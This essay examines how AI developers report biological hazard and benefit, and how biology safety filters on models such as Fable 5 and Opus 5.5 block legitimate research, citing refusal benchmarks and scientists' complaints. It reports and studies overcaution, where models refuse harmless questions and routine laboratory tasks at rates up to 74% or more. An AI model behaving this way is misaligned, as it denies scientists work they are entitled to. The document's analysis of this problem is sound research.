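Even a perfect trial of scientists using a model would not show how many patients the model will help. Transformer, a publication about AI, explains that this evidence takes so long to arrive because cells have to divide, mice have to breed, and researchers have to wait five years to learn whether a cancer treatment keeps people in remission for that long.

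Faster analysis shortens only part of this process. If analysis and design take two years of a ten-year drug programme, a model that did them instantly would still leave the other eight years.

A model might do more good by choosing better drugs to test. Suppose 10 in 100 drugs now succeed in clinical trials and a model raises that to 15. The same number of trials would yield 50% more treatments, although none would finish sooner. But to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, a developer would have to follow about 680 drugs chosen with the model and 680 chosen without it to the end of their trials. No developer could do that for a single model, let alone before releasing it.

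Benefits are also hard to attribute to a particular model. Transformer describes a dispute over a Moderna cancer vaccine that people in Silicon Valley cited as proof that AI now discovers vaccines. The developers had used machine learning, but early clinical trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Both sides can be partly right, because "AI" covers everything from routine statistical tools to chatbots. A system card would have to isolate one model's contribution, but developers may use dozens of models as a drug passes through several laboratories over ten years.

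Even if everyone agrees that a model found a drug, the model's benefit depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Two analysts who agree on every fact about the drug could therefore reach very different estimates. If the drug saves 10,000 lives a year and other scientists would have found it four months later, the model's benefit is about 3,300 lives. If nobody else would have found it for 20 years, the benefit is 200,000 lives, or 60 times as many.

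According to Transformer, no drug labelled as an AI discovery has reached the market. This is a fair reply to companies that promise to cure cancer, but it is much weaker evidence about whether current models are useful, because a drug that a model helped design this year could hardly have finished its trials.

### The same questions about hazard

Catastrophic harm is even harder to observe. If an event has not happened for T years, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/T per year. Two years without a catastrophic AI-assisted attack would therefore rule out only rates above about 1.5 a year. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% a year would take 3,000 years without an attack. Evidence of benefit builds up slowly as treatments accumulate, but a record with no attacks would look much the same whether the yearly risk was one in a thousand or one in a million.

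Developers therefore rely on proxies, which are safer or simpler tasks that stand in for the real one. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025), Cai explains that SecureBio tries to measure one specific capability with each test, then combines the tests to cover a route of attack. This approach makes each test easier to interpret, but it does not show whether one person could carry out all the steps in order. Cai also acknowledges that the group's virology test is limited to single exchanges.

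Deciding what score should cause concern takes further guesswork. In the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card, OpenAI notes that errors compound across the steps of a biological project. If a project has five steps and each works half the time, all five work only 3% of the time. If each works 80% of the time, all five work 33% of the time. OpenAI hypothesises that the danger rises sharply once success at each step is fairly likely, and proposes 50% as the level of concern for its test of protein binding. The argument is sensible, but it could support 40% or 70% almost as well. For its DNA-design test, OpenAI set the level at 80% in the same card and 90% three months later for GPT-6 Astra.

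Benefit proxies have an advantage over hazard proxies because they can use tasks biologists already do, such as repairing a failed protocol or analysing a dataset. A hazard test usually has to substitute another task for one that nobody can ethically perform. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking a harmless proxy against similar harmless tasks, and trusting it if it explains more than a quarter of the variation in people's performance on them. Researchers must then assume that the relationship also holds for a weapon. A benefit trial can avoid this assumption by giving scientists the real task.

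| What a developer wants to know | For benefit | For hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do relevant tasks? | Testers can use real research tasks | Testers often have to use harmless substitutes |
| Does it help the people who matter? | Scientists can take part | Volunteers have to stand in for attackers |
| What happens in the end? | Results arrive after years and are hard to attribute | Events are too rare to count |

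### How much the difficulty explains

The difficulty of measurement is a good explanation for why no system card estimates lives saved or expected deaths. It is a much weaker explanation for the lack of uplift trials with legitimate researchers, because the eight-week trial shows that the method works on ordinary biology. Its tasks included growing cells, assembling DNA and making a gene-therapy virus, which many new laboratory members have to learn. With a few changes to its introduction, the study could have been presented as a trial of AI in scientific training. But it was about biosecurity from the start, and one of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body.

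A model's total benefit is hard to estimate because it is spread over thousands of uses, whereas hazard can be concentrated in a few pathways. LifeSciBench alone covers seven kinds of work in seven fields, and a trial of plasmid assembly would provide little evidence about most of them. But a developer deciding how much biology to block needs to know what researchers lose in the areas the filter covers, such as virology, rather than the total benefit. Those areas are about as narrow as the hazard because they largely overlap with it. And for some hazards, such as the novel weapons that CB-2 concerns, testers can't list every pathway in advance.

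A related reply is that a safety decision may need only an upper bound on harm. If even a high estimate of the danger is acceptable, the developer can stop measuring. Benchmarks used to provide this bound easily, because a model that knew less than the experts was unlikely to replace them. METR argues that benchmarks alone can no longer do this, now that models beat experts on most of them. Trials can provide a bound instead, and Hong and colleagues' range suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by much more than 2.6. But they warn against treating this as a worst case, since later models, better tools or more skilled users could change it. Trials with nine people in each group can't set a tight limit, because even if both groups had the same average score, the results would be compatible with an effect of about one standard deviation.

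The argument about bounds also applies to benefit. A developer choosing between two filters that are both safe enough may need only a lower bound on the research that the stricter one would prevent. If even a cautious estimate of that loss outweighs the small reduction in risk, a more exact figure would not change the choice.

Vaccaro and colleagues also note that hazard trials are about the most a determined attacker could achieve, while benefit trials are about the average improvement for typical users. If anything, this makes benefit easier to measure, because ten ordinary volunteers can provide a rough average but reveal very little about what the most capable attacker in a thousand could do.

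Developers have a better excuse for not measuring benefit, because useful benefits can be too small to detect without a large trial. A 20% time saving would be valuable across thousands of laboratories, whereas a hazard trial may need to detect only a much larger effect, such as the fivefold improvement Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example. If scientists vary enough in speed that one standard deviation is a factor of two, a trial could detect a fivefold speed-up with about five people in each group, but it would need about 150 in each to detect a 20% saving.

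Each scientist could instead do one task with the model and a similar task without it, in random order. If scientists' speeds on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.5, this design would need about 76 people in total instead of 300. That is still a substantial study, about half the size of the one Hong and colleagues ran.

Developers also tend to believe that their models save far more than 20%. The graders' lowest estimate for Anthropic's crop-defence exercise implied that the model made planning about 20 times as fast, or ten times if the graders meant working days for one person. If even the smaller figure is roughly right, and teams vary in speed by the same factor of two, a trial with four teams in each group would very probably detect the difference. The trial would be slow, because the teams without the model might need 40 working days or more. Anthropic could avoid the wait by giving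 both groups 16 hours and comparing the quality of their plans.

Companies also often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, according to METR, which notes that four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial. METR suggests running trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using them to check the faster benchmarks. For hazard, this schedule is acceptable only if the developer can tighten safeguards later and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A benefit trial can more safely finish after launch, when its results could still show that a filter was blocking too much.

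## Why benefit claims appear outside safety reports

Developers publish most of their claims about benefit in launch posts and research articles, because system cards are meant to report on safety. A developer that ran a controlled trial of benefit would probably announce the result the same way, and might leave it out of the system card. The purpose of system cards explains where the claims appear, but not why so few of them rest on a controlled comparison.

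### From model cards to system cards

System cards grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every released model to come with a short record of its intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people. One example was a program that detects smiles in photographs. When it labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Such error rates could show someone choosing a program both whether it was useful and whom it would fail, so a model card did not need separate accounts of benefit and harm.

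OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 covered the dangers that the company and more than 50 outside experts had looked for in the model, and what OpenAI had done about them. OpenAI reported the model's exam results, such as a bar exam score around the top 10% of test takers, in the main technical report. In the card's section on weapons, OpenAI listed as a risk that GPT-4 could help people find obscure public information faster. A biologist would welcome the same help, but a document about dangers had no obvious place to record it as a benefit.

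Once developers adopted safety frameworks, they also used the cards to justify how they had rated their models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, for example, explains that an attacker must complete a chain of steps to cause severe harm, and describes the barriers OpenAI has placed along that chain. For this purpose, a developer needs a test only if it bears on a threshold or a safeguard. Developers don't always limit the cards to such tests, though. OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o had a short section on scientific capabilities, and some 2026 cards have life-science scores.

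### What reporting standards ask for

Standards for these reports follow the same pattern. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the framework that Reed and colleagues applied to three model reports, has six groups of questions, which cover the threat a test relates to, how testers built and scored it, how they got the model to do its best, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the developer's interpretation. None concerns benefit, which is reasonable in a standard for tests of dangerous capabilities.

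However, one stated aim of STREAM is to give outsiders the evidence they need to avoid both excessive and insufficient caution. Hazard results can show that a developer has restricted a harmless model, but not that the filter on a dangerous model is broader than it needs to be. To judge that, outsiders would also need evidence about the legitimate work the filter blocks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information by who should see it:

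- The public should get the research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, the main results and the study's limitations.
- Trusted experts and government agencies should also get full threat models and detailed methods.
- Specific weaknesses and training data should stay with the developer and others who need them to protect the model.

No tier includes results on useful tasks. The Forum opens by calling frontier AI promising for medicine, but the benefits it then weighs are those of disclosure.

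The tiers also give developers a reason to publish less about hazard as models improve. If a model crosses a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk, because details could help an attacker. Details of a trial in which biologists assemble a plasmid would seldom do so, so developers could publish more about many benefit trials than about hazard trials.

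### Launch posts and customer statements

Most of the claims about biology in Anthropic's June launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, rest on the judgement of the company's own scientists. Its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up "aspects of the drug design process by around 10 times". In one example, the model worked alone with protein-design tools and matched or beat skilled people, and nine of the 14 target proteins yielded strong candidates for drug design. Anthropic doesn't state in the post which aspects became faster, how long they took before or how many people it timed. If those aspects made up half the work, speeding them up tenfold would make the whole process only 1.8 times as fast.

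In a blind comparison, Anthropic's scientists also preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those from older Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Blinding is a strength, but the post omits the number of comparisons. If the scientists chose Mythos 5 in 16 of 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. With 160 of 200, the range would be 74% to 85%.

A preferred hypothesis can still be wrong, so laboratory evidence matters more. One of the model's hypotheses, about a protein in *E. coli*, agreed with the findings of an independent laboratory working on the same problem. Anthropic doesn't say how many other hypotheses anyone has tested, so readers can't work out a success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that there is much debate over whether current language models can consistently produce novel hypotheses.

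Customers supply another kind of evidence. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 took a day to make a change throughout a very large codebase, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Like the graders' figure for the crop-defence exercise, the two months is an estimate for work that nobody did. Anthropic also published comments from customers with early access, but it chose which ones to include, so readers can't tell from them how often the model disappointed.

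Most readers of Anthropic's post could not have obtained the biology benefits it claims, because Fable 5's filters at launch sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. STREAM has developers state which safeguards were active during a test, because testing a model only with safeguards on can make it look safer than it is. Benefit tests have the opposite problem, because running them with safeguards off makes the public product look more useful than it is. Anthropic does name Mythos 5 in each of these claims and explains the restriction further down the page.

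The post is also one of the few places where Anthropic discusses the hazard and benefit of the same result. It describes the model's skill with gene-therapy viruses as both promising for medicine and a sign of risk. Anthropic weighs the two, using the risk to justify broad filters and the promise to justify narrowing them later, but does not say how much benefit would justify how much narrowing.

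### Policy papers and press coverage

OpenAI's policy paper *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (April 2026) makes a broader case. It estimates that about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for life-science work at graduate or professional level, about three-quarters of them to find, compare and summarise scientific literature. People tend to abandon tools that waste their time, so this is some evidence of benefit. But the count would be the same whether ChatGPT saved each person five minutes a week (about 17,000 hours in total) or five hours (a million in total).

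The paper also profiles individual users. Valius Sciences, a company that analyses rare cancers with ChatGPT's help, found treatment leads for all 15 client tumours it examined in its first eight months. A lead is a therapy that a doctor could plausibly pursue, so the figure doesn't show how many patients improved. OpenAI also doesn't separate ChatGPT's contribution from the contributions of Valius's scientists and its unusually broad genetic testing.

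OpenAI cites better evidence for a competitor's product, AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. In the 2025 study it cites, researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted new experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher than comparable peers. The study had a comparison group, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. It came out about five years after AlphaFold 2 first appeared, whereas companies now replace their leading language models within months.

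Some benefit claims reach the public through the press. OpenAI shared its December 2025 findings about GPT-5's laboratory work first with Axios, which published them as *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025). Giving one outlet early access draws attention to a result, but the first account then appears before most outside biologists can comment.

### The protein-design results

OpenAI's protein-design work from November comes much closer to scientific practice. The company published a preprint and reported its failures as well as its successes. Its laboratory partner, Onava, made and tested the proteins. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five human target proteins. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding.

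At least one design worked for every target, so OpenAI could also have reported a success rate of 100% by target. Anthropic's nine out of 14 is a rate by target too, so it isn't comparable with 10.9%. That 10.9% is also an average across targets with very different results. IL-17A accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and TrkA for only one. If OpenAI tested similar numbers of designs for each target, the success rates for these two were about 28% and 2%.

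The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compared the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different sets of targets, and OpenAI's own results show that the choice of target matters a lot.

It's also hard to tell how much of the 10.9% is due to GPT-6.2, because one specialised model chose the amino acids for each shape and two others screened the designs before the laboratory made any. To isolate GPT-6.2's contribution, OpenAI could put shapes from RFdiffusion through the same steps for the same targets. This controlled comparison would be much cheaper than a trial with people.

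OpenAI also reported that its best internal model averaged only 0.38 at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, where 1 is a perfect match and a specialised program averages 0.93. As Faisal notes, the preprint has no data on how strongly the new proteins bind, whether they do anything useful once bound, or whether they are toxic. The protein design result is good evidence that the model can contribute to an early step in drug design, but it doesn't show how much time or money a drug company would save.

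Laboratory tests matter here because computer-based scores can mislead. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, OpenAI concedes that computer-based tests of protein models are often of limited value, since better scores may not make a model more useful in practice. The article presents OpenAI's work with Retro, a biotech company that helped develop and test the model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has invested $180 million in Retro, so confirmation from a laboratory with no stake in the work would have strengthened the benefit claim.

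### How the evidence compares with hazard findings

| Finding | Published in | Compared with | Who judged or measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 speeds up parts of drug design about tenfold | Launch post | The usual pace of work, with no method given | Anthropic's protein designers |
| Scientists prefer Mythos 5's hypotheses about 80% of the time | Launch post | Older Claude models, blinded | Anthropic's scientists |
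| 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for advanced life science | Policy paper | Nothing | OpenAI |
| 35 of 322 protein designs bind | Preprint and research post | Nothing in the same experiment | OpenAI's laboratory partner |
| Five teams using Mythos 5 plan an attack, all with critical gaps | System card | Nothing | Outside experts |
| GPT-6 Astra passes the warning level on three of four tests | System card | Human experts | OpenAI |

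The clearest advantage hazard findings have over benefit claims is outside review. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its biological content filters so the group could probe the model's abilities more deeply. On three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks, the version most like the released one outscored every model the group had previously tested, and SecureBio published this result under its own name. None of the benefit claims in the table had a reviewer with that combination of early access, independence and freedom to publish.

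The advantage in method is smaller. The attack-planning exercise had no comparison group, while the hypothesis test at least had a blinded comparison. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed existing studies and found that they were often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a clear improvement, but it was not part of the system cards.

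Developers' interests also affect how much readers should trust each kind of claim. A company has little reason to invent a finding of danger, because such a finding usually leads to costly safeguards, although it can also advertise the model's power. A finding that a model falls short of a threshold saves the company money, so it deserves more suspicion. The claimed tenfold speed-up helps sell the product, so readers would need outside evidence to trust it as much as they trust an unwelcome hazard score.

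### The opposite imbalance in biology papers

Papers written to present a scientific tool appear to have the opposite imbalance to safety reports, as one would expect if a document's purpose shapes what its authors measure. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogued 1,196 models from papers and preprints, mostly released since September 2024, and found a documented risk assessment for only 2.5% of them. Scientists who introduce a new model normally show that it outperforms older ones at something useful, although Epoch AI did not measure how often they do.

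The 2.5% overstates how often specialised models have risk assessments, because the catalogue also includes frontier language models, which account for 60% of the assessments. Epoch AI's percentages imply that about 18 of roughly 23 frontier models had an assessment, compared with about 12 of the remaining 1,170 or so (1%). These numbers are approximate, and AI systems extracted most of the data from the papers. Researchers gave full manual attention to only 72 models.

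This contrast has other explanations. Universities built most of the specialised models, and few universities have staff to assess biosecurity or a safety framework that requires it. Many of the models may also be harmless. Nearly half design proteins or small molecules, and a model that improves an industrial enzyme may need no risk assessment. The low rate therefore doesn't show that scientists are ignoring serious dangers. The post *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* makes the related point that a catalogue can record a model's size and safeguards without showing what people can do with the model.

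OpenAI's publications are better evidence that purpose matters, because they all come from the same company. OpenAI reported scores for useful biological research in the card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it built for biologists, but not in the card for the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, is an exception on the scientific side. Epoch AI lists it among the few specialised models with risk assessments and evaluations, so developers can report risk as well as benefit when they have a reason to.

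### Reasons to keep the two apart

The best argument for keeping benefit claims out of safety reports is that marketing could distort safety findings. STREAM cites Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and Merck's concealment of worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx as examples of what companies do when safety evidence threatens sales. It also describes AI companies testing several versions of a model to find one that does well on a benchmark, or comparing a new model with competitors' outdated scores. If system cards had to promote a product, these practices could spread to their hazard chapters.

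The two kinds of test also call for different settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* explains that the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to find their upper limit. Such a score would exaggerate the benefit to a biologist who uses the default setting. But a developer can solve this by reporting results at both settings, and it can protect the hazard chapter by having different staff write it. Neither problem requires looser standards of evidence for benefit.

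Publishing benefit claims outside safety reports makes it hard to judge a safeguard. At launch, a reader trying to work out how much Fable 5's biology filters reduced the model's usefulness could find the tenfold speed-up in the launch post and benchmark scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in the card. No document reported how much of the speed-up remained when Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic could have measured this by having the same protein designers repeat some of the work with Opus 4.8.

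Custom explains why a reader has to consult several documents. If it were the whole explanation, however, launch posts and research articles would include controlled trials with working biologists, and none of the launch and policy documents discussed here reports one for the developer's own language model. A lack of commercial motive cannot explain the absence either, because companies earn money by persuading drug makers that their models are useful.

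A company with that motive gains more from impressive claims than from precise ones. It can select favorable customer comments to publish, but a fair trial might produce a disappointing result. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear increase in how often beginners completed the main tasks. Experts using a newer model might do much better, but a company that already has a tenfold figure from its own staff takes a commercial risk if it runs a trial to check.

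## Biologists' criticism and the cost of blocked research

Biologists have a more immediate reason to want better measurements of benefit. A developer tests how much its model could help an attacker, finds the result worrying and adds a filter on biology. Scientists then find that the filter blocks ordinary work, and the developer can't tell them how much research is being lost because nobody first measured how much the model helped. Several studies from 2026 show that filters block a lot of legitimate work, but none measures the value of that work.

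### What the scientists were trying to do

Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, formerly chief scientific officer of the cell-engineering company Ginkgo Bioworks, uses frontier models for bioengineering. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes his description of that work in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration." Boyle named no project, but a benchmark he helped build includes bioengineering tasks. In one, a scientist wants small proteins that will stick to a cobra toxin, a task that resembles a step in developing an antivenom. The word "toxin" alone could set off a filter.

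*Asking open models about molecular biology* (Constantinides and Quick, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about a method used in diagnosing infections. A laboratory can look for a microbe by sequencing all the DNA in a patient's sample, but most of that DNA is usually human. One remedy is to burst the human cells with saponin, a soap-like plant compound, and digest the DNA that spills out. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, asked several models how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best in salty solutions. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor, Opus 5, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered.

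Two open-weight models scored 85% at maximum reasoning effort. Opus 5 scored 75% one setting lower, where the open-weight models scored between 60% and 75%. This is anecdotal evidence about model quality, because there was only one question and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers. The two scientists themselves call it a "single example". But it does show that Opus 5.5 refused a harmless question that an older Claude model had answered well.

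Lukas Weidener and his colleagues work on automated protein design, where a language model runs a chain of specialised programs, such as one that predicts a structure and another that proposes a sequence. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) points out that a refusal at any step ends the whole run instead of making the result slightly worse. The researchers had seen one company's model answer a routine request that another company's model refused in the same week.

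These accounts can't show how common the problem is, because people who have had no trouble with a filter have little reason to write about it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, has no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem or play it down. Its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* draws on interviews which suggest that safeguards often restrict benevolent use of AI agents in biology.

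### Fable 5 from June to November

Some of these complaints predate Fable 5, but its launch on 9 June made the problem much more visible. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a quick backlash when AI researchers learned that the model would send biology and chemistry questions to an older one. HLTH (2026) reported that Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went only to selected biology researchers and participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity programme.

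In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's hazard tests had suggested that the model could give an attacker help unavailable elsewhere, and the company believed that misuse could be catastrophic.

Anthropic also argued that harmful and beneficial requests can look the same. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. An attacker can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research, but a broad filter would also block a chemist trying to develop a drug like captopril.

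Anthropic also considered timing. It says that a precise filter takes repeated work to build, and that waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. A very broad filter let programmers, lawyers and other users start using Fable 5 immediately, but it hindered biologists.

Anthropic reported in June that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, which could be true even if nearly every biology question were blocked. If 30 of every 1,000 sessions concern biology and the filter stops all of them, the average is 3%. The low average reflects how few users ask about biology, so it doesn't show how often biologists are blocked.

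Before Anthropic revised the filter, one observer quoted in The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". In the weeks before 7 August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the filter blocks, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the filter. In the company's own tests, biology questions then went to the fallback model about 85% less often. Users could get more help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, and doctors with clinical tasks.

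Professional researchers gained much less. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. An 85% cut in blocked questions could leave these users no better off. If the original filter blocked 850 everyday questions and 150 professional ones each hour, allowing all the everyday questions and none of the professional ones would reduce the total by 85%.

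Anthropic offers professionals the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved users access to Claude models with less restrictive biology safeguards. The programme was still invitation-only when the 5.1 models came out on 1 September, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor. Biologists without an invitation therefore had no approved way to use the model's full abilities for at least 12 weeks after the June launch.

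By November researchers could apply to the programme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as available through it to vetted life scientists. By default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may deter a drug company with confidential compounds. Anthropic is developing a system to monitor data stored on the customer's own infrastructure instead.

### How often models refuse legitimate biology

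Three groups systematically tested AI models' refusals in 2026. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) asked models single questions. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents longer tasks, usually with data files to analyse. Weidener and colleagues compared requests that differed mainly in the protein involved, and their tests in May included 19 models.

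| | BioTIER | BioSecBench-Refusal | RefusalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless or routine requests | 144 | 61 | 47 |
| Riskier requests | 249 on catastrophic topics, 149 on dual-use research | 46 with a concealed hazard | 47 borderline, 47 dual-use |
| Systems tested | 52 models | 16 pairings of a model with agent software | 19 models |
| Main result on refusals | Most models refused under 2% of harmless questions, the strictest 23.7% | 7% to 74% of routine tasks | 0.1% to 94.6% of all requests |

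RefusalBench has the widest range. Its requests come in sets of three that share a task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target. The target is an ordinary human protein in the first request, a protein from a dangerous microbe in the second, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism in the third. Weidener and colleagues put each request to each model five times. The most permissive model refused about once in 705 attempts.

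The strictest model refused 94.6% of all requests. Since the three risk levels have equal numbers of requests, it must have refused at least 84% of those about ordinary human proteins, even if it refused all the others. A cancer researcher working on a standard drug target would have found that model almost useless for these tasks.

A high refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a model recognises danger. Weidener and colleagues also use Youden's J, which is essentially the refusal rate on risky requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus and was no better at spotting dual-use requests, so its extra caution mostly affected harmless work.

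BioSecBench-Refusal tests AI systems on tasks closer to a biologist's everyday work. Fourteen experts adapted its 61 routine tasks from published research. The other 46 tasks look harmless but contain a hidden hazard, often in an attached file. Wintermute and colleagues ran every task three times on each system and found that nearly all the systems refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Claude Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both.

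Most refusals came from the developer's filter, before the model had processed the task. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined 4%. Systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more of the hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that filters react to suspicious words.

That explanation is plausible, but the test exaggerates the problem somewhat. The routine tasks tend to contain words such as "pathogen", while the hazardous ones were written to avoid obvious warning signs. A filter that relies on keywords would do badly on such a test even if it worked fairly well on typical traffic. The 74% rate therefore applies to legitimate work that sounds dangerous, and much of biology doesn't sound dangerous. Boyle is also one of the study's two corresponding authors, so its results don't independently confirm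 his complaint.

BioTIER gives a more reassuring picture of most models. Its 15 experts wrote 542 prompts, and Marshall and colleagues put each one to every model ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7% of the harmless questions, more than any other model, and most of its mistakes were on subjects close to the dangerous ones. It also refused the largest share of the riskier questions, 96.4%. But Sonnet 4.6 and the three next-strictest models shared one weak point, a high-risk subject on which some of them answered as many as 83% of the questions.

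GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless questions, but its filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. This is probably because BioTIER's harmless questions are mostly short and conceptual, while the routine tasks ask for detailed analyses of biological data. The same model could therefore answer nearly all of a student's questions but block much of a professional's work, and a developer that reported only the BioTIER result would leave out the blocked work.

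The BioTIER results also leave out some of the legitimate research that refusals would block. Of the 398 questions that a public model should refuse, 149 (over a third) are about dual-use research, and Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to ask them. A model that refuses one of these questions scores a success, even though the same refusal would stop a virologist with a legitimate project.

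The studies differ on what is legitimate. BioSecBench-Refusal classifies designing a protein to bind a cobra toxin as routine work, while RefusalBench puts designing one to bind a bacterial toxin in its dual-use group, where refusing improves a model's Youden score. The bacterial toxin is under tighter legal control, which may justify the difference. But either protein might lead to a treatment, and neither score reflects that.

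Refusal rates can also change quickly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the 144 harmless questions on 29 October. By 5 November, Anthropic had raised this to 56.7%, or roughly 28 more questions. The model still refused about 99% of the riskier questions, so there was almost no loss of protection by this measure. Even then, Opus 5.5 refused far more harmless questions than any of the 52 models in the original study, so the refusal of Quick's question about saponin was probably not an isolated mistake.

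### What a count of refusals leaves out

The loss from a refusal depends on what the scientist does next. Someone with a simple question may rephrase it or ask another model, and lose a minute or two. In Constantinides and Quick's comparison, a scientist refused by Claude would have lost little by turning to DeepSeek's model, which produced an answer graded 85% in under four minutes for about five cents.

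A few refusals can waste more research time than many minor ones. Suppose one filter blocks 1,000 simple questions that scientists can answer elsewhere in five minutes each. The total loss is about 83 hours. Another filter blocks ten laboratories' overnight analyses, and each laboratory loses two eight-hour days rebuilding its work around a different model. That loss is 160 hours.

Small error rates also compound in automated work. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of steps, each independently, a ten-step analysis has only a 60% chance of finishing without interruption (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A developer that tested single questions would report an over-refusal rate of 5%, even though about 40% of its users' ten-step analyses would be interrupted.

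None of these counts includes the scientists who have stopped asking. If virologists learn that a model always refuses them and take their work elsewhere, the developer will see fewer refusals, and its filter will appear to have improved. The count also includes each fallback as a complete loss, although a weaker model often gives a good answer. On most of the life-science tests in Anthropic's June card, Opus 4.8 scored within about ten points of Mythos 5.

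Anthropic has published one result that comes closer to measuring the loss from blocked research. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, so any consistent difference between their scores should be due to the safeguards. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. If that result were typical, the safeguards would stop the model from completing about 1% of the tasks it could otherwise complete for scientists.

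It is probably not typical of the work biologists complain about, because the test covers scientific research generally. For protein design, Anthropic gives a score of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2. Molecular design was one of the areas still blocked in August, so the comparison is missing where the loss is likely to be largest. Even a complete set of scores would not show how much time a laboratory lost to the filters or which projects it abandoned. Marshall and colleagues list the real-world burden on legitimate scientists among the questions they have yet to answer.

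### Would measuring benefit have prevented it?

Imprecise filters would probably have blocked too much even if Anthropic had measured benefit carefully. The company already knew that it was blocking harmless questions and regretted it. It fixed most of these errors by giving the filter clearer rules and better training examples, which did not require knowing the value of an answer about laboratory results.

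Differences between developers are also evidence against reporting as the main cause of over-blocking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all base their safeguards on thresholds for harm. If those thresholds alone caused over-blocking, the three developers' models should refuse harmless questions at similar rates. But the strictest Claude models answered between 76% and 90% of BioTIER's harmless questions, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 98% or more. GPT-5.5's poor result on the longer tasks weakens this argument, since it suggests that OpenAI's filter also blocks a good deal of professional work.

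A developer can sometimes add protection without making a model refuse many more harmless questions. Marshall and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for risky questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between May and July, apparently because Google had added or tightened an external filter. The share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Reaching the strictest models' rate of about 95% may be harder, because every model that refused over 90% of risky questions also refused at least a tenth of the harmless ones.

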